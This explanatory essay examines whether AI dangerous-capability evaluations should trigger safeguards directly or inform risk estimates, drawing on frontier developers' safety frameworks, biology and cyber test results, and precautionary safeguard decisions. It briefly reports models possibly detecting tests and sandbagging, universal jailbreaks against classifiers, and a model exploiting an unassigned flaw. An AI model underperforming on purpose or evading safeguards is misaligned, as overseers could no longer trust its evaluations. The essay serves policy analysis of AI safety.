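# Whether dangerous capability evaluations should trigger safeguards without producing risk estimates

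## Dangerous capability evaluations and two ways to use their results

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Developers of the most capable models run these tests before they release a new one, and some bring in outside organisations to run more. When a result is worrying, some people think the developer should strengthen its protections straight away. Others think the developer should first estimate how likely the model is to contribute to real harm and how severe that harm would be, then decide whether the risk is acceptable.

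On October 26, 2026, for example, three weeks before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI gave early versions of the model to SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. SecureBio gave them the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about research and laboratory work with viruses. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61%, compared with a baseline of 21.6% for human experts. SecureBio ran the test with OpenAI's external filters switched off and left out the questions that the model refused to answer. The score therefore measures what the model knows, and a member of the public using the finished product would have access to less of that knowledge.

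Before launch, OpenAI determined that the model met its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, and it applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the relevant passage from the system card, the document where a developer describes its tests of a new model and its protections. The passage describes what the model can do but gives no figure for the chance that anyone will use it to make a weapon.

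SecureBio's work also led to a change in the model itself. One of its tests consists of requests for help getting dangerous DNA orders past the screening that commercial suppliers use. An early version with the filters off refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every one. The versions with full protections had refused these requests all along, so the weakness mattered only if someone bypassed the filters or had permission to work without them.

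### Tests, safeguards and thresholds

Evaluations vary widely in cost and in what they can show. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes the common types in its *Frontier Capability Assessments*. In the cheapest, evaluators compare a new model's scores on benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) with those of an older model that the developer already judged safe enough. In a bottleneck assessment, experts name a skill whose absence stops most would-be attackers, such as practical laboratory technique, and evaluators check whether the model can supply it. In a threat simulation, which is more ambitious, novices carry out a long stretch of a mock attack, some with the model and some without, and evaluators compare how many in each group succeed.

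All of these results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. Testers can give the model tools, prompt it more skilfully, train it further or let it reason for longer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update*, the company runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". It tests everyday behaviour, such as how the model handles disallowed content, at the lowest setting because that is closer to how most people use the model.

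A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an example from Anthropic. Small automated systems called classifiers detect certain biology requests to its Fable 5 model, and when one flags a request, a model with less biological ability answers instead. Anthropic accepted the loss to users because misuse of Fable in biology "could potentially be catastrophic". Developers also ban accounts, restrict some abilities to vetted customers, and protect the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief could use to run the model without any filters.

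Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out in advance how tests and safeguards connect. Its central element is usually a capability threshold, a level of ability at which further safeguards are called for. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card defines the High threshold for biology as the point at which a model "could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". The next level, Critical, concerns an expert pursuing a new pathogen.

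No test measures "meaningful help" directly, so somebody has to decide which scores indicate it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, describes a test in which the model predicts how well certain bat coronaviruses enter the cells of various mammals. OpenAI set an "indicative threshold" of 0.75 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and remarked that setting one was difficult. The model scored 0.42. In a newer test, GPT-6.2 Astra had to run a simulated laboratory by itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it had not yet decided what score on this test would be concerning.

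### Two rules for the same score

Under the trigger approach, a developer that trusts its evaluation score compares it with the capability threshold. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer applies the safeguards attached to that threshold before release. The developer needs a test, a threshold and a list of safeguards, but does not have to estimate how likely harm is.

The other way to use the score is as one input to a risk estimate, which covers how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The developer compares the estimate with its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. If the estimate is too high, the developer adds safeguards and estimates the risk again. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call the tolerance a "risk threshold" and take examples from older industries. In US aviation,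 the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, they suggest limiting how many percentage points a system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

In symbols, the trigger rule calls for safeguards when $S \geq T$, where $S$ is the score and $T$ the score that stands for the capability threshold. A very simple risk rule for biological weapons would call for them when

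$$N \times \Delta p \times H > R^*$$

Here $N$ is the number of people who try to make such a weapon each year, $\Delta p$ is the amount by which the model raises each person's chance of success, $H$ is the number of deaths from a success, and $R^*$ is the number of extra expected deaths a year that the developer will tolerate. A virology score provides only indirect evidence about $\Delta p$, and the other three values have to come from other sources. $\Delta p$ is a difference because the formula concerns marginal risk, meaning the risk that the model adds beyond what people could already do without it, including with other companies' models.

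Risk estimates can be expressed in words instead of numbers. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developers did not intend) as "low rather than very low". Readers can tell which way the estimate moved, but not by how much.

The two uses can be combined. Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies use a risk tolerance to help set capability thresholds, then act mainly on those thresholds, because they considered AI risk estimates "highly unreliable". Critics of the trigger approach want the tolerance stated openly and in numbers.

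### What lies between a score and actual harm

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses the image of a ladder and a gate in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026). The gate is the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular person or group. The ladder is the expertise, money, materials, equipment and staff they have for reaching it. A state laboratory already has most of these resources and a lone amateur has very few, so the same model can make the outcome feasible for the laboratory while leaving it far out of the amateur's reach.

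Who would misuse the model therefore matters a great deal. OpenAI's threat scenarios for GPT-6 Astra distinguish lone attackers, non-state groups, state programmes, insiders and AI agents acting by themselves. These actors differ in skill and intent, and a capability test cannot measure intent. The people most able to use the model's help may not be the novices described in the High threshold. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. That statement does not establish the scientists' purpose.

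CSIS also points to steps that a chatbot cannot do for anyone, such as obtaining biological materials and experimenting by hand, and cites two results that show how much these can matter. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate trial, where novices had to do the laboratory work themselves, mid-2025 models made no significant difference to how many finished a sequence of tasks. OpenAI assumes in its biology threat model that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so it worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of its filters.

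Society's defences come last in the chain. DNA suppliers can screen orders, health agencies can watch for outbreaks, and manufacturers can produce vaccines and treatments. These defences change over time even if the model doesn't. CSIS notes that the US government had still not finished an update of its DNA screening framework that was due in August 2025. That update would change the risk from a model without changing the model's virology score.

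### How much a score is worth as evidence

Because so many links separate the test from the harm, people can agree on a score and still disagree about its evidential weight, or how much it should change anyone's belief about real-world harm. The laboratory trial that CSIS mentions is the best example.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless stand-in. Half the participants could use only the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group.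 Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Models that beat experts on written questions did not help more novices complete the work, which is a reason to doubt the value of benchmarks. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is because benchmark questions come from experts who know the technical terms, while a novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. They also found that people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

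The same paper also gives reasons for concern. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest hindrance and a more than twofold gain. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the core tasks. The models also date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against reading their results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial weakens the inference that a model with a high benchmark score can make a novice capable. It is much weaker evidence that the help is negligible, and it cannot show how much a late-2026 model would help a trained biologist.

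High scores can mislead in other ways too. GPT-6 Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI thinks the result may be inflated because the model's training data included old flaws. On one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and broke in using a different one it recalled. In biology, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) raises the concern that benchmarks built from published charts and images may not reflect how ambiguous ordinary laboratory results are.

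Low scores are even harder to interpret. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a failure may be the testers' fault. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) therefore argue that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper one. That is hard to reconcile with the "upper bound" OpenAI hopes to get from maximum reasoning effort. Barnett and Thiergart's main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which exploited 5% of the software flaws of a certain type on one benchmark. When researchers gave it better tools, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

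Some negative results are still useful. For misuse by people, as Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge, testers only have to be better than the attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. They are probably better at this than amateurs, but may not be better than a state.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 led to such a dispute. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare expertise needed to create a new chemical or biological weapon. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), outside reviewers agreed that the model was probably below that threshold, but they were uneasy about the evidence. Only three experts had given feedback on chemical weapons. On a task of designing genetic sequences, the model could use up to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), worth about $50, while the human participants had two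 to three hours of highly paid time. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They also objected that no third party had checked the conclusion.

Low scores are also open to doubt because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and Mowshowitz worries that the model might be deliberately underperforming on the biology tests. He offers no direct evidence of this, but a developer that relies on a low score has to assume that the model did not deliberately underperform.

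A developer that uses the trigger approach can answer that it does not need to settle the dispute about evidential weight before it acts. It applies the safeguards when a model reaches a set score. This may not avoid the dispute, since someone still had to choose the test, decide how much effort to put into drawing out the model's capabilities, and pick the score that counts. Setting a capability threshold also raises the question of acceptable risk. A company that releases models below the threshold with fewer safeguards is treating the remaining risk as acceptable, and it may have made that judgment without writing it down.

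## How a test result triggers a safeguard

In September 2023 ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models and is now called METR, proposed that developers write down in advance which model abilities they could not yet handle safely. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists what such a policy should cover. The developer states which observations would make it unsafe to continue, which protections contain the danger, and how it will detect early warning signs. It also states whether it will pause if a model passes the limit before the protections are ready, and how outsiders can check that it follows the policy.

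The appeal of tying safeguards to test results was partly political, because METR wanted a policy that would suit both people who favoured a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it too early to worry. If the tests are accurate, development stops when dangerous abilities appear and continues when they don't, so the two groups can support the same rule without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

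Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, generalized it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have protections Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay release or further development if those protections are missing. Karnofsky calls X a tripwire. In his main example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a "substantial chance" of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. His later *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposed six capabilities that might deserve such commitments.

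The notes to the Carnegie Endowment paper give rough figures for the example. The malicious person probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10%. This tripwire therefore includes the probability that an attempt succeeds, but the commitment doesn't require an estimate of how many people will try.

Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development.

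### Anthropic's version 2.2, step by step

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect in May 2025. Anthropic replaced it in 2026, but it is still a good example because it covers the whole procedure, from the threat to what happens when a safeguard is late.

The procedure starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, how, and which missing skill currently stops them. Anthropic had to make a "compelling case" that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threat models, and that none it had left untested carried substantial risk. The company therefore had to make some judgment about likelihood at the start, when deciding what to test for.

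Anthropic's first capability threshold for weapons of mass destruction was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. It compared what these people could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year. It conceded that this comparison is "hard to make in practice" and that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It also kept a more detailed list of worrying capabilities, which it treated as sensitive.

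Full testing is expensive, so Anthropic did not repeat it for every model. It ran a quick check first and moved to the full assessment if "effective compute" had risen fourfold or six months had passed. A fourfold rise in effective compute meant that the model had improved on relevant tests as much as it would have if Anthropic had trained it with four times the computing power. Over six months, better prompting, tools and extra training would have accumulated. The officer in charge of the policy could also order a full assessment at any time.

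In the full assessment, testers used versions of the model without the safety training that might hide its abilities, assuming that attackers could bypass that training or steal the weights. They had to consider the tools, extra training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could obtain.

Even a careful test goes out of date, because people find better ways to use a model and the developer goes on improving it. The simple rule $S \geq T$ therefore needs a margin:

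$$S \geq T - (e + g)$$

Here $e$ is the ability the testers may have failed to bring out, and $g$ is what the model may gain before the next full test. Anthropic's original 2023 policy had a fixed sixfold buffer. If one measures that buffer in effective compute, the effective compute of a model just below the warning level could grow fourfold before its next test and still be a factor of 1.5 short of the threshold. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because, it said, the science was not mature enough for "confident predictions about the precise buffer". From then on its staff made informal forecasts of how much test results would improve. Such a margin still depends on predicting the model's abilities, but not the harm people might do with them.

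The next step is to compare the result with the threshold. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could keep its existing safeguards only if it made a positive case that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Otherwise, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In a footnote, Anthropic said it expected a substantial period in which models would not be demonstrably close to the threshold but it would still be unable to rule out the danger, which is what happened in 2025. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the decision and had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults, before going ahead.

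A model that failed this comparison needed AI Safety Level 3 safeguards for both its use and its weights. Specialists had to attack the protections on the model in use and show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. Anthropic also had to detect and fix successful attacks quickly. It had to protect the weights against criminals, terrorists and ordinary insiders, but not against state programmes that targeted it specifically, and it expected this security work to take 5–10% of its employees. The same two people then decided whether the safeguards were good enough, while testers checked that the model had not reached the next threshold.

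If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or sending certain requests to a weaker model. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from service or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. If only the protections against misuse by customers were late, training could continue. Anthropic thought the harshest measures should "rarely be necessary".

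One footnote let Anthropic lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without comparable safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the danger. That is a claim about marginal risk, so the company would have had to judge risk to use the exception, though not to apply the ordinary rule.

### Where OpenAI and Google DeepMind put the burden of proof

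OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the same main parts but doesn't require a separate argument that a model is safe when its test scores are low. Every model within its scope goes through automated tests, each with an indicative threshold, such as the 0.75 that OpenAI set for its coronavirus test. If the scores stay below these levels, an internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model has not reached the capability threshold and recommend no further action.

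A high score alone isn't decisive either. The group uses "holistic judgment" and can ask for deeper evidence, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. It then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI recognises the problem of weak elicitation and, in the framework, treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

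OpenAI's thresholds also define "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This definition is half of a risk tolerance, because it sets no limit on how probable such harm may become.

OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Under the 2025 framework, the company must halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not yet specified them and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August, iClarified's *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026) reported that the company had paused some internal work on Astra, then unreleased, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the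 Critical level. OpenAI said it was applying the same principle as in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology.

Ten days after that report, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described a rewrite of the framework and new monitoring that adds about 20% to computing costs. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards. The page still linked to OpenAI's announcement of the 2025 framework.

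The trigger worked in one respect, since OpenAI slowed some of its work before it was sure of the danger. But the company was still deciding what the safeguard should be when the model it was for already existed, which if-then commitments are meant to prevent. By November it could describe protections for each stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against large-scale misuse after release.

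Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, creates a safety margin by setting an "alert threshold" below each of its main thresholds, which it calls "Critical Capability Levels". The alert should go off if the model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The company then analyzes how close the model is to that level and how much risk it poses. The usual response is to add safeguards, but if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may change the alert threshold instead.

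If the assessment shows that a model has reached none of these levels, Google DeepMind treats its risk as acceptable. If a model reaches a critical level, the company may release it only with a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and only after the "appropriate governance function" agrees. The framework doesn't identify that body. It may consider, among other things, how often people have tried to misuse such models and whether a competitor's model already offers the same help with weaker protection. Google DeepMind thus assesses much of the likelihood of harm only after a model reaches a critical level, and does so in words rather than numbers.

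Even its thresholds are partly about risk. The threshold for biological and similar weapons refers to help that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale", and expected harm is normally a probability multiplied by a severity. In practice, testers look at what the model can do and infer the expected harm from that.

The differences between the companies matter most when the evidence is mixed. All three companies judge the evidence themselves, though they also want to sell the model. Suppose a model scores highly on every written biology test, but nobody has run a laboratory trial with novices. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy would have called for the stronger safeguards unless the company could find some other good argument that the model was well below the threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, the advisory group could ask for more research or decide either way. Google DeepMind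 would analyse the alert and then choose between safeguards and a new alert threshold.

### A number that is not a risk estimate

Most of these decisions rest on judgment, but a trigger can be strictly numerical. METR noted in its comparison that xAI and the coding company Magic rely on quantitative benchmarks much more than most developers do. Under xAI's 2025 risk management framework, a model could be released only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries", which are requests that xAI wants its models to refuse.

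The 5% limit is a share of test questions, not a risk tolerance. It doesn't measure how many people will ask such questions, whether they have a laboratory, or whether the answers would help them. It also isn't a capability threshold, because a model that could guide a weapons programme would pass if it refused 96% of the requests. A model that knew nothing useful about viruses would fail if it tried to answer everything.

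The same 5% answer rate could go with a serious risk or a negligible one, depending on the model's knowledge and the other safeguards around it. If every attempt had an independent 1-in-20 chance of getting an answer, a user who tried 14 times would have a better than even chance of getting at least one, because $1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 0.51$. Real attempts are not independent. A determined user learns from each refusal, and the company may ban the account after the third try. The limit does give a clear result, since anyone with the questions and the model can check whether xAI met it.

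### How well the arguments for the approach hold up

The main argument is that developers can measure capabilities more reliably than risk. Risk estimation usually starts from past accidents, and there have been hardly any catastrophes involving AI. Koessler and colleagues explain that analysts must instead rely on models of how harm might happen and on expert opinion, both of which are less reliable. The events that matter are rare and extreme, and some are of kinds nobody has thought of. No one has all the relevant information either. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about hostile groups and society's weak points.

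There is a strong argument against basing safeguards on a risk estimate alone, but using test results instead is harder than that argument makes it sound. Karnofsky describes an experiment that would show whether a model helps people without expertise produce and release a weapon. Researchers would tell capable people without expertise to do this, give some of them the model, and compare the two groups. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can use a harmless substitute in a laboratory, or have a human expert play the part of a future AI to find out which steps people need help with. Most evaluations are much simpler, and test whether the model can answer questions that are easier than the real task.

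An easy test is useful while models fail it, since a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to be a good adviser. Once a model passes, as the best ones now do in virology, the test can't show whether it is above or below the threshold. A score is easier to produce than a risk estimate, but the thresholds are about whether a novice could make a weapon with the model's help, and determining that involves some of the same difficulties as estimating risk.

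Supporters also argue that setting a rule before the results come in reduces the temptation to choose a convenient threshold, because nobody yet knows which product the rule will delay. Koessler and colleagues make this argument for risk tolerances too, but add that a fixed tolerance gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Capability tests can face the same problem, since a company that has promised to act on a high score has less reason to work hard at getting one.

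The record so far is mixed. Anthropic originally treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 it decided that the levels it first chose did not need those safeguards, and made the ability a trigger for further investigation instead. In the same revision it stopped fixing its tests in advance, because such tests could miss new dangers or be too conservative. OpenAI's 2025 framework removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions of its framework in 23 months.

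All of these changes may be honest learning in a young field. Karnofsky expected many early tests and safeguards to look ill-conceived within a year or two. But a company that is learning from experience may publish very similar revisions to one that is finding reasons to drop a promise. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes a more suspicious view. It imagines a commitment made in 2020 to pause if an AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. The post argues that models have since done this or nearly done it, so developers should pause as if they had made the promise.

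This is weak evidence because nobody made that promise and the post picks its triggers with hindsight. A trigger from 2020 might have been a bad one, as Anthropic came to think its own trigger from 2023 was. Still, people easily get used to abilities that once seemed alarming, and a company that can rewrite its own rules has little protection against this. Publication helps somewhat, because outsiders can see that a threshold has moved and ask why. Anthropic's board had to approve changes to version 2.2, and the company had to publish each new version, with a record of the differences, before it took effect.

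Speed is the most practical argument for letting a test result trigger safeguards directly. A developer with a threshold and a ready list of safeguards can act as soon as it trusts the score. Anthropic aimed to finish its testing and decision within about a month. SecureBio had three weeks before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, which left little time for a full study of risk but was also too short for the best capability tests, such as the eight-week laboratory trial with novices. Fast decisions therefore depend on quick tests, which strong models now pass easily. When Anthropic retested every three months, its teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing, so it lengthened the interval to six months.

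A developer can still act quickly if it adds the safeguards first and investigates afterwards, but this leads to more false alarms. METR worried about this in its original proposal, where it was not sure that anyone could build tests that caught real warnings without constant false alarms.

False alarms are more likely if companies ignore the likelihood of harm when they set thresholds. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and gave little attention to how probable that harm was. This can make thresholds too strict, since attackers may never get access to the model and society may improve its defences. OpenAI's criteria for choosing which capabilities to track, for example, require an identifiable causal pathway for a danger to count as "plausible", but set no minimum probability. Thresholds that are too strict make the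 model less useful to ordinary users, such as biologists who get answers from a weaker model.

Ignoring likelihood can also make thresholds too lax. If very many people attempt a crime, slightly raising each person's chance of success may do more damage than greatly raising it for a crime that almost nobody attempts. A threshold based solely on the size of the increase would trigger safeguards only for the rare crime.

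One complaint about using test results to trigger safeguards is that the thresholds may be uneven across dangers. Regulators can compare risk limits for different dangers because the limits can use the same unit, such as expected deaths. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US rocket launches, which once had three separate limits, each of 30 in a million, for debris, toxic release and blast. Because the three were in the same terms, regulators could replace them with one combined limit of about 100 in a million. Capability thresholds for helping a novice make a weapon and for automating a cyberattack have no common unit that would allow this.

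*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review on the AI Lab Watch site, describes the High threshold for AI self-improvement as reasonable, the High threshold for cybersecurity as vague, and the Critical threshold for cybersecurity as extremely high. It finds the High threshold for biology unclear, since it could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat or 100% of them. Those readings differ by a factor of 10,000, and a company could follow the written rule under either.

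Karnofsky argues that many different threats call for the same protections, above all strong security for the weights, so a threshold in slightly the wrong place may still lead to the right safeguard. Google DeepMind, for example, recommends the same security level for its critical levels in weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, although it thinks society can defend itself much better against some of these than others. This argument is less convincing for restrictions on what a model will say. Blocking biology questions does not prevent cyberattacks, and each restriction limits a different group of legitimate users. The position of the threshold therefore matters a good deal for these restrictions, and a capability test cannot show whether the protection is worth what users lose.

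## Safeguards added because danger could not be ruled out

In May 2025, under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 protections, while saying that it did not yet know whether the model needed them. This was a precautionary activation, in which a developer adds safeguards because it cannot show that a model is clearly below a capability threshold, even though it has not found that the model crossed it. OpenAI made the same kind of decision two months later, and again in 2026.

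### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic distinguishes tests that can rule danger out from tests that can rule it in. A rule-out test is easy enough that a model that fails it probably lacks the dangerous ability. A rule-in test is harder and usually compares people working with and without the model, so a strong result is good evidence of danger. Most of the tests Anthropic ran on Opus 4 were rule-out tests.

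In the test closest to the feared scenario, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Opus 4 with its protections removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, and scores averaged 25% without the model and 63% with it, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic's threat analysis had suggested that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

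Opus 4 was therefore on the acceptable side of the lower threshold, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the danger. The small groups justify some of that caution. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 points on either side of both averages, so the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3 if the true averages lay at opposite ends of those margins. On the other hand, every participant's plan contained critical failures.

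Anthropic's other biology tests gave mixed results:

| Test | Level that would cause concern | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules danger out, above 80% rules it in | 83% |
| Second long virology task | Same | 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above it, as was the previous model |
| Questions about biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 | Beat them on 17 |
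| Getting DNA designs past screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | None |
| Laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four parts | Human level on three |

Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the model for three days. They found that it substantially increased risk in some parts of the process but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

Anthropic did not use a formula to turn these results into a decision. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, tested at the same time, scored between the two lines on both virology tasks (55% and 63.5%), so those tasks alone did not rule out the danger. Its ratio in the planning exercise was 1.70. After weighing all the evidence, Anthropic judged Sonnet 4 to be below the threshold and released it with ordinary protections.

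Anthropic had also partly decided to add the safeguards before Opus 4's results were in. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), after releasing its previous model the company decided to protect its next most advanced one even if it had not determined that this was necessary. It wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and it expected to improve them through use. Opus 4 might therefore have received the same safeguards even if its scores had been somewhat lower.

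The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers that check users' prompts and the model's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous content. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them mainly against universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections on many questions. It also paid outsiders to find such jailbreaks and monitored conversations afterwards for any the classifiers had missed. To protect the weights, it limited how fast data could leave its secure systems. The weights are so large that copying them out at that speed would take a long time, and staff might notice. *Activating ASL-3 protections* says Anthropic may remove the protections if it later finds that Opus 4 is below the threshold.

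Anthropic did not publish a probability of harm, but it said that it was unsure how an improvement on a test translates into the real world and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model. It also described the 2.8 threshold as keeping risk "at acceptable levels". The company had therefore considered the size of the risk when setting the threshold, even though its announcement presented the decision as one about capability.

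### ChatGPT agent

On July 17, 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it was treating the system as High capability in biology, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

Few of the tests showed a large improvement. On 350 questions about fixing problems in virology experiments, the system did no better than OpenAI's earlier models, all of which beat the human average of 40%. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it scored higher than the earlier models but below the median expert's 42%. The system improved most clearly on work that required searching through many publications. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of this kind chosen by SecureBio, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model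 averaged 1.5.

Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that would not refuse dangerous requests. They rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10 and thought it could greatly help graduate students and others with laboratory experience. They also found mistakes that could waste months of a partly trained person's work. The people it helped most were therefore more skilled than the novices in OpenAI's threshold.

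OpenAI justified its decision by noting that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that improvements which look minor one at a time can add up to reach that level. This is a sensible precaution, because a developer that compares each new model only with the last one may always find little change. But it also means that almost any improvement would have triggered the safeguards, so we can learn little about this particular system from the decision.

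One OpenAI employee said that releasing ChatGPT Agent without strong protections would have been "deeply irresponsible", according to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025). OpenAI trained the system to refuse help with weapons and to avoid detailed, practical answers on biology that could be used for good or harm. An automated filter picked out conversations about biology and passed them to a second model, which could block an answer. Staff could ban users and, in extreme cases, report them to the police. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks on early versions, which OpenAI fixed before launch.

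OpenAI then tested whether the system, with its safeguards on, helped novices. People with scientific training outside biology took two one-hour quizzes about making dangerous biological agents. Average scores were 44.7% without the system and 50.5% with it on one quiz, and 37.8% and 36.9% on the other. OpenAI concluded that the system had no large effect. The results are some evidence that the safeguards worked, but they can't show whether the model needed them, because nobody used it with the safeguards off.

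OpenAI gave no figure for the chance of harm before or after adding the safeguards. Three weeks later it released its next main model, GPT-5. The *GPT-5* system card explains the High classification in almost the same words.

### Cybersecurity in 2026

OpenAI later applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity. The system card for *GPT-5.3-Codex*, a model built for programming, describes the company's first launch at the High level in that field. OpenAI again lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but added safeguards because it could not "rule out the possibility".

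On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, according to Qiaeru's *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). In testing, Astra took over a computer through its web browser and also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to gain full control of it. Within 25 days of its statement, OpenAI concluded from this investigation that the model met the threshold. By the launch two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated the level as a finding instead of a precaution.

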